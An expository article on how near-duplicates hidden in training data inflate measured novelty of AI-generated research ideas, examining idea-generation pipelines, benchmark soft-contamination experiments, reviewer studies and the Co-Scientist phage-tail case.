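# Hidden near-duplicates in training data and the novelty of AI-generated research ideas

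## What counts as a new research idea, and how a hidden source distorts the count

Language models now write research proposals, mathematical proofs and whole scientific papers, and researchers have tried to count how many of the ideas in them are new. These counts can be too high because the enormous body of text used to train a model may already contain an idea, in an old paper, a forum post or a proof that the people judging the output have never seen. If a model produces an idea that already exists, the idea is a *rediscovery*, however the model arrived at it. The earlier text that contains its substance is the *prior source*. Claims that AI systems can carry out research on their own depend on these counts, so it matters how many rediscoveries they include.

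### Where a model's ideas come from

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the model text piece by piece and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece. In post-training, the developers use examples and feedback to turn the model into a useful assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its help page *How do you use personal data in model training?* that models "do not store text like a database" and cannot look up the original text afterwards. But an idea in the training text can still change the numbers in a way that leads the model to reproduce it later, with no record of its origin.

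Nobody has read the training data, partly because most developers keep it private. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes the data behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and other sources such as text generated by other models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers every year, found that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. The index's average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year.

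The other obstacle is size. Even when developers publish their training data, as a few do, there is too much of it to search without a machine. Researchers usually use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for texts with similar content. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, needed about two days on eight high-end processors to compute embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text. That covered all the post-training data of Olmo 3, a model with public data, but only 1% of its pretraining data.

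A model on its own answers prompts. To get research ideas from it in bulk, engineers build a system around it, and the one that Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, describe is a simple specimen. It works like this:

1. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to 120 papers on a topic, and the model scores them for relevance.
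2. The model writes 4,000 short "seed" ideas for the topic. Every prompt contains worked examples, and about half also contain the titles and abstracts of ten retrieved papers.
3. The system compares the seeds with one another by their embeddings and drops the repeats. About 5% survive.
4. The model expands each survivor into a *research proposal*, with a problem, a method and planned experiments.
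5. In a *novelty check*, the system retrieves the ten most relevant papers for each proposal, and drops the proposal if the model judges any of them equivalent. This check and a similar one for feasibility together removed about 1% of proposals.
6. The model ranks what is left through five rounds of paired comparisons.

Newer systems keep this outline and add steps after it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which also discards ideas that are too similar to papers it finds. The system then writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. One of three manuscripts that the team submitted to a machine learning workshop scored above the average acceptance threshold.

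In Si and colleagues' system, only the novelty check compares a finished proposal with outside work, and it can compare only what the search returns. Removing repeats makes the ideas differ from each other, but all of them could still be old. No step compares a proposal with the model's training data, and for a private model, nobody outside the company could add one.

### New to the world, to the judge, to the model

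"New" has three meanings here. An idea is new to the world if no prior source exists. It is new to the judge if the person or model assessing it does not know of a prior source. It is new to the model that generated it if it appeared in neither the training data nor anything the model received while running.

Suppose a 2016 workshop paper proposes a way to tell when a question-answering program is guessing: shuffle the paragraphs of the document it draws on, ask again, and distrust any answer that changes. Ten years later, a language model proposes the same test under a different name. The test is new to a reviewer who missed that workshop, but not to the world. Whether it is new to the model depends on whether the paper was in the training data. If the workshop's website went offline years ago and no one kept a copy, the model worked out the test for itself, even though the test had already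 been published.

So an idea that is new to the world is new to everyone, but an idea that neither the judge nor the model knows may still not be new to the world.

Philosophers of creativity drew part of this distinction long before language models. Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, calls an idea *psychologically* creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and *historically* creative if, in addition, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden adds that one might fairly withhold the credit if an adult had been talking around the topic and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas, a caveat that fits language models closely.

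Historical creativity is roughly "new to the world" and psychological creativity roughly "new to the model". Boden has no separate term for "new to the judge", but her definition of historical creativity depends on what the judge knows, because it requires that no one else has had the idea "so far as we know". Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, points out that Shakespeare's own image counts only on the assumption that he did not borrow it from an earlier writer such as Petrarch. Every claim that something is new to the world rests on what somebody knew or looked up.

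Mathematicians have had the same difficulty without AI. An online index lists 1,105 of Paul Erdős's many conjectures, with 685 marked "open" at the end of October 2025. Some of those had already been solved, but the index had no record of a solution. In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that ten problems the index had not marked as solved had published solutions. They also mention that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved.

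*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable definition of "new to the model", as the degree to which an output expresses information or patterns "not readily present" in the model's pretraining text. This definition needs a companion test of quality, because nonsense is also absent from the training data, so the team kept only correct answers when it compared subjects such as arithmetic. The team could measure novelty this way only because it chose SmolLM, a family of small models with public pretraining data.

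### Four routes to a match

An output can match existing work for several reasons. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine scholars who draft an essay with ChatGPT. One paragraph closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by Smith that none of the scholars has read.

Smith's argument may have entered the model in training. Earp and colleagues think the closest human parallel is advice from a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago and has forgotten doing so. Anthropic says its training data also includes chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, so an unpublished idea that a researcher typed into one model could in principle turn up in a later one.

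Or the system may have retrieved Smith's paper from the web or a database while it ran. In that case, someone could, at least in theory, trace the idea back to the paper and add the missing citation.

The source may also have been in the prompt. A hurried user might paste in Smith's article, or a paper that cites it, and not check the output closely. In an automated system, the engineers supply this text. One of the worked examples in Si and colleagues' prompts summarises Chain-of-Verification, a published method in which a model drafts an answer and then checks it by asking itself questions. If that system proposes another self-questioning method, the model probably should not get credit for the whole idea.

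The remaining possibility is that the model reinvented the argument and Smith had no part in it.

Smith published first whichever of these routes the model took, so "new to the world" is false. Whether the output supports the claim that *the model can think of new things* depends on the route. If the model had Smith's argument from its training data, its search results or its prompt, the output doesn't support that claim, because the model may have passed on what it had. If the model reinvented the argument, the output does support it, just as the girl's remark about sleep is to her credit. Reinvention should therefore matter a good deal to someone wondering whether models could ever make discoveries, though it need not matter to a journal editor deciding whether to print the result.

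Finding Smith's paper in the training data would not quite settle whether the model took the idea from it or reached the idea independently. Earp and colleagues note that a text as common as the Bible leaves a strong trace in a model, while a single obscure article has a tenuous link to any particular output, and the model might have produced the same paragraph if Smith had never written anything. This makes the cases hard to sort, because the obscure sources that judges are least likely to recognise are also the ones where coincidence is most plausible.

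### Copies, paraphrases and semantic duplicates

All of this assumes that one can say when two texts contain the same idea. A *near-duplicate* is a text with the same substance as another, whether or not the wording matches. If the invented paper from 2016 reads "Shuffle the paragraphs, ask again, and distrust any answer that changes", its near-duplicates could look like this:

- An exact copy: "Shuffle the paragraphs, ask again, and distrust any answer that changes."
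- A close paraphrase: "Rearrange the paragraphs, repeat the question, and treat a changed answer as unreliable."
- A *semantic duplicate*, with the same content in little or none of the same wording: "We estimate confidence from the stability of outputs under random permutation of the context."

A search for matching words catches the copy immediately and may catch the paraphrase, but it finds almost nothing to match in the semantic duplicate, the version that reads most like a research proposal. Davydov and colleagues explain that word-for-word overlap approaches zero as the passage to be matched gets longer, so paraphrased material looks highly original.

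Programming tests show how many duplicates go undetected. In that setting, "the same idea" has a fairly precise meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. One test problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which is a list that contains other lists. The reference answer uses a stack of unfinished lists. The matching training text does the same job with a function that calls itself on each inner list, and the two programs look quite different.

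Developers run filters to prevent *contamination*, the presence in training data of material that a test assumes the model has not seen. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried the published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. They call what remains *soft contamination*. Duplicates are even harder to identify among research ideas, because no one can check whether "solving" one proposal would solve another. Two proposals may share a method but address different problems, or share only half a method, so someone has to decide how much overlap makes them the same idea.

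### The confound

In a typical study, researchers use judges' ratings to report how novel a set of proposals is. The published conclusion is about whether a prior source exists, but the ratings measure only whether a judge recognises one.

The review form that Si and colleagues used shows how easily a reviewer can mistake an idea that is new to them for one that is new to the literature. Its top score is for an idea "very different from all existing ideas", but it only encourages reviewers to search for related work and does not require it. One reviewer justified a rating by calling the idea "one that I have not heard of before", so a statistic about the literature included a rating based on what that reviewer had heard of.

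If judges never reject a new idea by mistake, they overcount new ideas by the share of proposals whose prior sources they miss. Let *p* be the share of proposals that have a prior source, and *r* the share of those sources that the judges recognise. The judges will count 1 − *pr* of the proposals as new, but the correct figure is 1 − *p*, so the overcount is *p*(1 − *r*). For example, if 30 of 100 machine proposals have prior sources and the judges spot 10 of them, they will count 90 new ideas when there are 70.

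People reinvent things too, but when a study compares them with machines, the error cancels only if *p*(1 − *r*) is the same for both groups. Suppose 30 of 100 human proposals also have prior sources, but mostly in recent, well-known papers, so the judges spot 20. The people score 80 and the machine 90, though each produced 70 new ideas. These figures are invented, but such a gap is plausible because a model's training data covers far more than any reviewer has read. This is a confound, since it can raise one group's score above the other's even when both are equally original. When experts rate AI ideas as more novel than human ones, as they did in Si and colleagues' study, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the AI was more inventive or its sources were less familiar.

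More careful wording would avoid part of the trouble. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a community register of AI work on the Erdős problems that sorts some of its entries by whether comparable literature was known beforehand, was found afterwards or was "not identified". The last label means only that no comparable literature has been found, and some may still exist.

### Why "plagiarism" is the wrong word for the measurement

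Some researchers use a harsher term than rediscovery. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work that AI-generated research documents resembled, and called a considerable fraction of the documents "smartly plagiarized". That term implies wrongdoing, although the experts were looking for similarity.

*Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes plagiarism of ideas as "essentially a form of intellectual theft" and lists possible penalties for misconduct, up to dismissal and the loss of a degree. It reports on a commentary by scientists at Northwestern and the US National Institutes of Health that would hold the person who uses the tool responsible. Yet the scholars in the Smith story did not knowingly copy anything and could not have cited a paper they had never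 heard of. Earp and colleagues call this a "perpetratorless crime" because Smith loses credit she deserves, but it is hard to name a culprit. If the model reinvented her argument, it is doubtful that anyone wronged her.

Arguments about fault also tend to depend on intention, which no similarity score can measure. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from a new model. One concerned how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions, and the mathematician Stephen Miller said its proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his. He accused the company of running over other people's work "in a deliberate way", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Another critic, Francesco Fournier-Facio, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper and blamed the publicity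 around it. OpenAI said it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. Outsiders can hardly settle what anyone intended, but they can check whether the 2016 paper contains the argument.

A hidden source does harm even when nobody is to blame. Earp and colleagues extend their story so that García finds a subtle error in Smith's paper in 1978 and Müller fixes it in 1981. Readers who see an AI present Smith's idea as new won't learn about the error or the fix from it, and may have to rediscover both.

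## How existing work comes back in new words

Si and colleagues published four sample proposals from their system. One, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", deals with a familiar problem. Language models give wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so users would like a score for how far to trust each answer. The proposed method would produce this score by having the model attempt a problem several times and measuring how well the attempts support one another.

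Gupta and Pruthi, who asked experts to look for sources instead of rating novelty, matched the proposal to a method already published in *Generating with Confidence* by Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023). The match scored 5 out of 5, which Gupta and Pruthi reserve for proposals that correspond one-to-one with the methods of one or two earlier papers.

### The same method with its parts renamed

Step by step, the two methods compare like this:

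| Step | Lin, Trivedi and Sun | Semantic Resonance |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Ask the model the same question several times | Have the model make several attempts, using different prompts |
| Compare | Score each pair of answers for similarity | Check each attempt against the others for consistency and mutual support |
| Combine | Put the scores in a "weighted adjacency matrix" | Put the results in a "resonance graph" |
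| Measure | Calculate how closely the answers hang together | Calculate a "resonance score" from the graph's connections |
| Report | Use the result as the uncertainty estimate | Convert the score into an uncertainty estimate |

"Resonance graph" is a new name for the graph of a weighted adjacency matrix. The matrix is a grid of numbers in which the entry in row 2, column 5 records how similar answer 2 is to answer 5. The graph shows the same information by drawing each answer as a dot and joining the dots with lines, thicker for more similar answers. Suppose a user asks a model five times when a certain bridge opened. If four answers are 1932 and one is 1923, thick lines join four of the dots, and the model's confidence is probably fairly high. If all five years differ, all the lines are thin, and the user should look the date up.

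Some details differ. Lin and colleagues score similarity by counting shared words, or with a small separate model that judges whether one sentence implies another. The proposal uses the language model itself, and someone could call this a variation worth testing. But Lin and colleagues read the proposal and confirmed the expert's assessment. They had an interest in doing so, since it credited them with the idea, though the authors whom Gupta and Pruthi consulted did not always agree with the experts. In four cases they lowered an expert's score by two points or more.

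"DualDiff", a sample paper from The AI Scientist, received the same score. It combines two diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and uses a gate to set the weight of each. Gupta and Pruthi found an identical gate in the Switch Diffusion Transformer of Park and colleagues (2024), who confirmed the match. DualDiff's "diversity loss" also closely resembles the earlier paper's "diffusion prior loss". But another part of the idea, working at two resolutions, resembles a different paper, so DualDiff looks more like a blend of two sources than a copy of one.

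Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the rewording could be adversarial, meaning that the model has learned to disguise existing work. The Semantic Resonance case can be explained without this. The system prompted its model for new ideas, and a model can describe a method it has learned in whatever words suit the request. The novelty check removed only about 1% of proposals, so it can't have done much to select for well-disguised ones either.

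A deliberately disguised copy can also keep traces of its source. Gupta and Pruthi gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the title and abstract of the LongRecipe paper and told it to write a proposal that nobody could trace back to the paper. GPT-4o renamed all three parts of the method but kept its figures: training on 30% of the target text length, using over 85% less computing, and needing one 80-gigabyte processor for one day. Someone who invented the method independently would be unlikely to arrive at all four. Gupta and Pruthi mention no copied details like these in their discussion of Semantic Resonance, only a shared structure.

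The shared structure does not show how the idea got into the proposal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the proposal, may have been trained on Lin and colleagues' paper, which came out before the model's training cutoff of April 2024. But about half of the system's idea prompts included the abstracts of ten retrieved papers, and a search on uncertainty could easily have returned this one. Or the model may have come up with the method independently, since repeated sampling, similarity scores and graphs are all standard tools.

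### Learning the content without the wording

The training route requires a model to use what it learned from a text without repeating the text. This could happen because training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, and learning the procedure in a worked solution, as well as the phrasing, helps it predict how the solution continues. The model can then apply the procedure to a question that is worded quite differently.

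Spiesberger and colleagues tested this on benchmarks, standard sets of problems that developers use to compare models. By their definition, a semantic duplicate of a test problem may pose the same task, pose a more general one, or supply the key insight needed to solve the problem.

They first looked for accidental duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. For each test problem, they used embeddings to find the closest 0.1% of training texts, took up to 100 of these from each of five datasets, and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate of the problem. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs the first had flagged. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

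Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data and the first judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate. But in a check against human labels, the first judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, 100 candidates per problem would produce at least one false match for almost every problem, so the figures depend heavily on the second judge. False matches matter little for the MBPP result, because the single closest text was already a duplicate for about 90% of problems. For CodeForces, the share rose from 28% with the closest text to 76% with the closest hundred, and some of that rise could be false matches.

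Standard filters removed few of these duplicates. Most look for stretches of identical text, such as 13 words or 50 characters in a row. The Olmo team's own procedure would have removed 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones, and Anthropic's published procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 would have removed less than 1% of either. All the methods together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Filters sometimes miss exact copies too. The Olmo 3 data contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

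Finding a duplicate in the training data does not show that it affected the model. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original problems from both halves and on a control, a different benchmark of a roughly similar kind. If only the half with duplicates improves, the model has learned particular answers. If both halves improve but the control does not, the model has learned something about that benchmark, which they call *shallow generalization*. The scores below are in percent, and ranges cover several ways of making the duplicates.

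| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies (trained half / other half) | After semantic duplicates (trained half / other half) | Control, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.3, then 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 50.1, then 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3, then 67.0 |

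The clearest result comes from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program builds from a tree of clues and deductions. The team made duplicates by writing new stories around the same or nearly the same tree. Training on the new stories raised scores by about 20 points, as much as training on the originals did. Scores rose equally on mysteries that had no duplicate in the training set, so the model had mostly learned how this kind of mystery works. Scores on the control stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it from the start.

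On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by almost nine points. The team suggests that shuffling the clues, swapping the categories and paraphrasing the text all at once may have made the puzzles too different from the originals. ZebraLogic was also a poor test because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of it.

Training on exact copies of half the MBPP problems taught the model particular answers, raising its score by 16.6 points on that half and only 2.4 on the other. Semantic duplicates gave smaller but more even gains of 8.7 and 7.2 points. They also raised its score on a control set of other Python problems by nearly 12 points, so the effect of this "contamination" begins to resemble ordinary learning.

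Training on text about the same subject was not as effective as training on duplicates. When the team trained on texts that were close to the test problems by embedding but were not duplicates, scores on MuSR and MBPP hardly moved, and the ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%.

Those experiments used a high concentration of duplicates, so the team also tested a more realistic rate. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were true duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 texts. The team copied this rate for MuSR, whose problems had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. They put four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a set of 10,000 training examples and trained three models on ten passes through the set. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on a clean set when tested on mysteries that had no duplicates.

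The duplication rate is realistic for one problem, but the experiment duplicated 125 problems at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. The result for Olmo 3 is also less certain than those for Alibaba's two Qwen models, which showed a clear gain by halfway through training. At that point Olmo 3 had shown no advantage on the mysteries without duplicates, and part of its final gap arose because the clean model got worse, falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

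All of this concerns problems with correct answers, not research ideas. A benchmark supplies the problem and a way to score the solution, while a system that writes proposals has to choose its own problem, and nobody can mark the proposal right or wrong. The models were also small by current standards. A direct test for ideas would train two copies of a model, one with Lin and colleagues' paper and everything derived from it and one without, and count how often each copy proposed the paper's method.

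Two of the findings probably carry over to research papers. Word-matching filters should do no better on papers than on programming exercises, since a paper can be reworded in at least as many ways. A model can also use what it learned from a text where the wording is different, as happened on MuSR and MBPP.

The gains on mysteries without duplicates suggest that a model could reproduce a published idea without having read the paper it came from. A model that has read a hundred papers on uncertainty may learn their general method, which is to sample several answers, compare them and turn the comparison into a score. It could then produce a particular version of that method that somebody has already published. A search of the training data would not find the matching paper, even though the model had taken nearly all of the idea from related papers.

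### Whether one obscure paper is enough

The obscure papers that judges are least likely to know are also the ones models retain least. Models are far more likely to repeat a passage word for word if it occurred many times in training, which is why they can recite famous speeches but not the average workshop paper. It is still unclear whether a model has to see an idea as many times as a quotation before it can reproduce it.

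Spiesberger and colleagues' dose experiment gives a partial answer. With four duplicates and ten passes through the data, the models were trained on each duplicated mystery 40 times in some form. For Olmo 3, the 20 exposures in the first five passes produced no measurable gain on the other mysteries. It is therefore doubtful, though still possible, that a single exposure to a single paper often has a visible effect. The experiment used small models, did not test a single exposure, and measured whether answers improved rather than whether the models recalled an idea.

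The wording of the repeats seems to matter as well. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied problems, while rewordings helped more with other problems. If that holds for papers, ten descriptions of a method by ten different people would help a model apply it in a new setting more than ten copies of one abstract would, and they would be harder to find with a text search.

Few published ideas exist in only one text. A typical machine learning paper has a preprint, a conference version, an abstract in several databases, perhaps some code with instructions, and a sentence of summary in every paper that cites it. These are semantic duplicates of all or part of its central idea. Spiesberger and colleagues note that companies now often produce training data by having models rephrase existing text on a large scale, which could turn one paper into several before training begins. An idea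 can therefore appear dozens of times in the training data even if no reviewer on a panel has seen it.

If a model's output matches a truly rare text, such as the forgotten 1975 article in Earp and colleagues' story, the model seems more likely to have combined well-known parts than to have memorized the article. Semantic Resonance could have arisen the same way even though its source is not especially rare, because every step in the table above is widely known. Still, rare sources probably account for more of the independent reinventions, and often-repeated sources for more of the copying.

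### A source within reach: the phage-tail hypothesis

A model can look up a source instead of remembering it. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of Gemini-based AI agents that propose, debate and revise hypotheses. Its most famous result concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and usually a tail that injects the DNA into a bacterium. Some stretches of bacterial DNA use these parts to move between cells. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), occurs in many species of bacteria, although a phage's tail can normally attach to only a few. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how cf-PICIs cross from one species to another.

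By 2024 Penadés's team had an answer but had not published it. In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés recounts that when Google asked the team to try its system, they set it a question they had already worked on. Two days later Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses. The first matched the team's own conclusion that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages and so expand their host range. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, Penadés was so startled that he wrote to ask whether Google had accessed his computer, and Google told him it had not.

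News coverage assumed the system could only have worked out the answer from scratch. The BBC's headline was *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) explained that the team had withheld its results because of a pending patent, and it concluded that Co-Scientist "could have known nothing of it".

That is right about the unpublished results, and nobody has produced evidence of a leak. But Horizons described those results as showing how these viruses "use the tails of other viruses", and the team had published that much two years earlier in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), with Penadés as lead contact. The paper reports that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and need only the tail from a phage. It also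 reports closely related cf-PICIs in very different bacteria, and suggests that either they can enter an exceptionally broad range of hosts or they are very old and have diverged inside separate groups of bacteria. *PICI thieves* (Schmidt, Faith and Secor, 2023), a commentary in the same issue, repeated the main finding about capsids and tails.

It is harder to tell what information Co-Scientist had. The BBC mentions "a short prompt", and Google's *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* mentions "only minimal background information". Both phrases describe what the researchers typed in, a small part of what the system could use. The question itself was a strong hint. The team writes in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that it asked how "capsid-forming" islands could spread across species. Alqurainy and colleagues had coined the name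 "capsid-forming" in the 2023 paper, and anyone who looked it up would find a freely available article with the theft of tails in its title. The article was also old enough to have been in the model's training data.

The top hypothesis follows easily from this. Cf-PICIs need only a tail, and they live in many species. Phage researchers also generally knew that the tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can enter. If all three are true, the obvious guess is that cf-PICIs use tails from several kinds of phage.

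The 2023 paper does not take that step, and it does not contain much of what the team found later. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, studied a strain of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* in which the phage that activates the cf-PICI has the wrong type of tail for it. The cell bursts and releases capsids that are full of DNA but cannot infect anything because they have no tails. The team mixed these capsids with loose tails from phages that infect a different species, *E. coli*. The capsids and tails joined into hybrid particles outside the cell, and the tail determined which species a particle could infect. Google's one-sentence version of the hypothesis covers the diverse tails but does not mention that capsids leave the cell without tails.

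The 2023 paper is a prior source for most of the hypothesis, but not all. Co-Scientist did more than retrieve it. The paper's expert authors had the same facts and left two explanations open, whereas Co-Scientist chose the one that turned out to be right and added a mechanism. Good scientists often do this with other people's papers. But this is a single success on a question the researchers picked, so it doesn't show how often the system would succeed, and it is much weaker evidence of originality than an answer with no published basis would be.

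Comparing two days with several years is also misleading. Google's Co-Scientist only produced a hypothesis in its two days, while the team spent years proving one with mutant strains, electron microscopes and transfer experiments.

The researchers' own descriptions of the result fit this reading better than the headlines do. Penadés says the system "was able to look at the available evidence" and arrived at the hypothesis his team had reached through years of work. A later release, Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, presents such systems as a way to speed up human insight, not replace it. The team also assessed all five of Co-Scientist's hypotheses and reports that some opened new lines of research in its laboratories. Those hypotheses may be better evidence of new ideas than the famous one, because the team did not already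 have the answers.

Later accounts omit most of these details. The team had done the experiments before it asked the question, but *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* cites the case as an example of "end-to-end discovery", in which the system generated a hypothesis and experiments then validated it.

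## Why reviewers, human and machine, rate known ideas as new

To estimate how often a model has new ideas, researchers ask experts to rate many of them rather than rely on one striking hypothesis. Si and colleagues did this with over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, and the experts rated a model's proposals as more novel than those of their colleagues. Gupta and Pruthi later gave experts proposals from the same system and told them to look for the source. The experts found one for about a quarter of the documents they examined.

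### How the comparison worked

Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers $300 each to write one proposal within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best. Most were PhD students, and on average they had published 12 papers. Each chose one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving mathematical problem solving. Every idea had to concern prompting, which means changing the instructions a model receives to get better results. For each human proposal, the team's system wrote one on the same topic, so neither side could score higher by picking more exciting topics.

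For a third set, the study's first author chose 49 of the system's ideas by hand instead of using the system's own ranking. Seventeen of these were also in the other machine set, which left 81 different machine proposals across the two.

Writing style could have revealed which proposals were machine-generated, so all the proposals followed one template and a language model then rewrote them in the same style. The first author checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human and machine proposals apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. The machine proposals were still longer, averaging about 1,190 words against 900.

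Seventy-nine reviewers, 24 of whom had also written proposals, produced 298 blind reviews. On a ten-point novelty scale, the human ideas averaged 4.84, the machine ideas selected by the machine 5.64, and the hand-picked machine ideas 5.81. The review form describes a 5 as different from existing ideas but not different enough for a new paper, and a 6 as probably different enough. The machine's lead of at least 0.8 points is most of the one-point step between those ratings. The lead was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point.

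The AI's ideas were compared with ordinary ideas from good researchers, who may not have been at their best. Thirty-seven of the 49 human writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

### What reviewers had time to find

Reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes reading each proposal, scoring it on five qualities and writing a few sentences to justify each score. The form asked them to name similar papers only if they gave a low score, so a reviewer who suspected that an idea was old had the extra work of finding the earlier paper.

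Many reviewers did look for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews link to existing papers to explain why a method is not novel. But even a conscientious reviewer can miss the source, as the reviews of "Semantic Resonance" show. This is the proposal that matches Lin and colleagues' published method under new names, and three reviewers gave it a 6 for novelty. One wrote that they had not seen "(and couldn't find)" any earlier work with exactly the same idea. This reviewer linked to a related paper and identified the "resonance graph" as the new part. The other two compared the proposal with self-consistency, a well-known method that samples several answers and takes the most common one. All three recognised the kind of method it was, but none named the paper by Lin and colleagues. Searching for "resonance graph" would probably not have helped, since the graph has a different name in that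 paper.

Reviewers seem to have had less trouble recognizing known ideas in the human proposals. They noted that the proposals often applied an existing technique to a new problem or added a step to a familiar method. One reviewer wrote that an idea differed from program-of-thought, a known prompting method, only by one added step. Si and colleagues conclude that human ideas are more grounded in existing research but may be less innovative. That could be true, but reviewers would make the same comments if people merely borrowed from better-known papers and kept the usual names.

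The scores were also noisy. When the team split the reviewers into two halves and compared which ideas each half ranked at the top and bottom, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. By the same measure, agreement was 66% at NeurIPS 2021 and about 72% at ICLR 2024, two large machine learning conferences where reviewers judge finished papers. This noise mostly averages out over a hundred reviews, so it doesn't explain why the AI-generated ideas scored higher, but it makes a single proposal's score a poor guide to whether the proposal is new.

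### After the experiments

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same three researchers (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one a human or machine idea from topics that person had chosen. The recruits spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper each. Another 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the 19 human and 24 machine ideas, before and after the experiments.

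| | Human ideas | Machine ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, then 4.90 | 5.78, then 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40, then 4.48 | 5.65, then 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, then 4.78 | 6.00, then 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, then 3.97 | 5.38, then 3.41 |

After the experiments, the machine ideas' novelty scores fell by a full point while the human ideas' scores did not fall, a significant difference. The machine ideas lost their earlier lead and finished slightly behind on every measure, but with only 43 projects these final gaps could easily be chance, so they don't show that the human ideas were better.

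The fall in novelty scores is odd because the second group of reviewers was rating the same methods as the first. The researchers could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. One possible explanation is that reviewers of a finished paper pay more attention to earlier work, because the paper has to compare its method with existing ones. A reviewer of one machine idea complained that the paper "lacks comparison with previous work". These reviewers also spent longer on each review, about 52 minutes. The other explanation is that poor results may have disappointed reviewers and made the methods look less original than they were. Reviewers in the first study who found an idea exciting also tended to call it novel (the correlation was 0.72), and excitement about the machine ideas fell even further than novelty did.

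The follow-up cannot tell these explanations apart because nobody checked how many of the 24 machine-generated ideas had a prior source. Whether a method is new does not determine whether it works.

### Telling experts to assume a source

Gupta and Pruthi instructed 13 experts to presume that the documents they were given were plagiarised and to search for the sources. Most of the documents came from Si and colleagues' system, running on the same model they had used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To save money, Gupta and Pruthi had the system produce 500 seed ideas per topic instead of 4,000.

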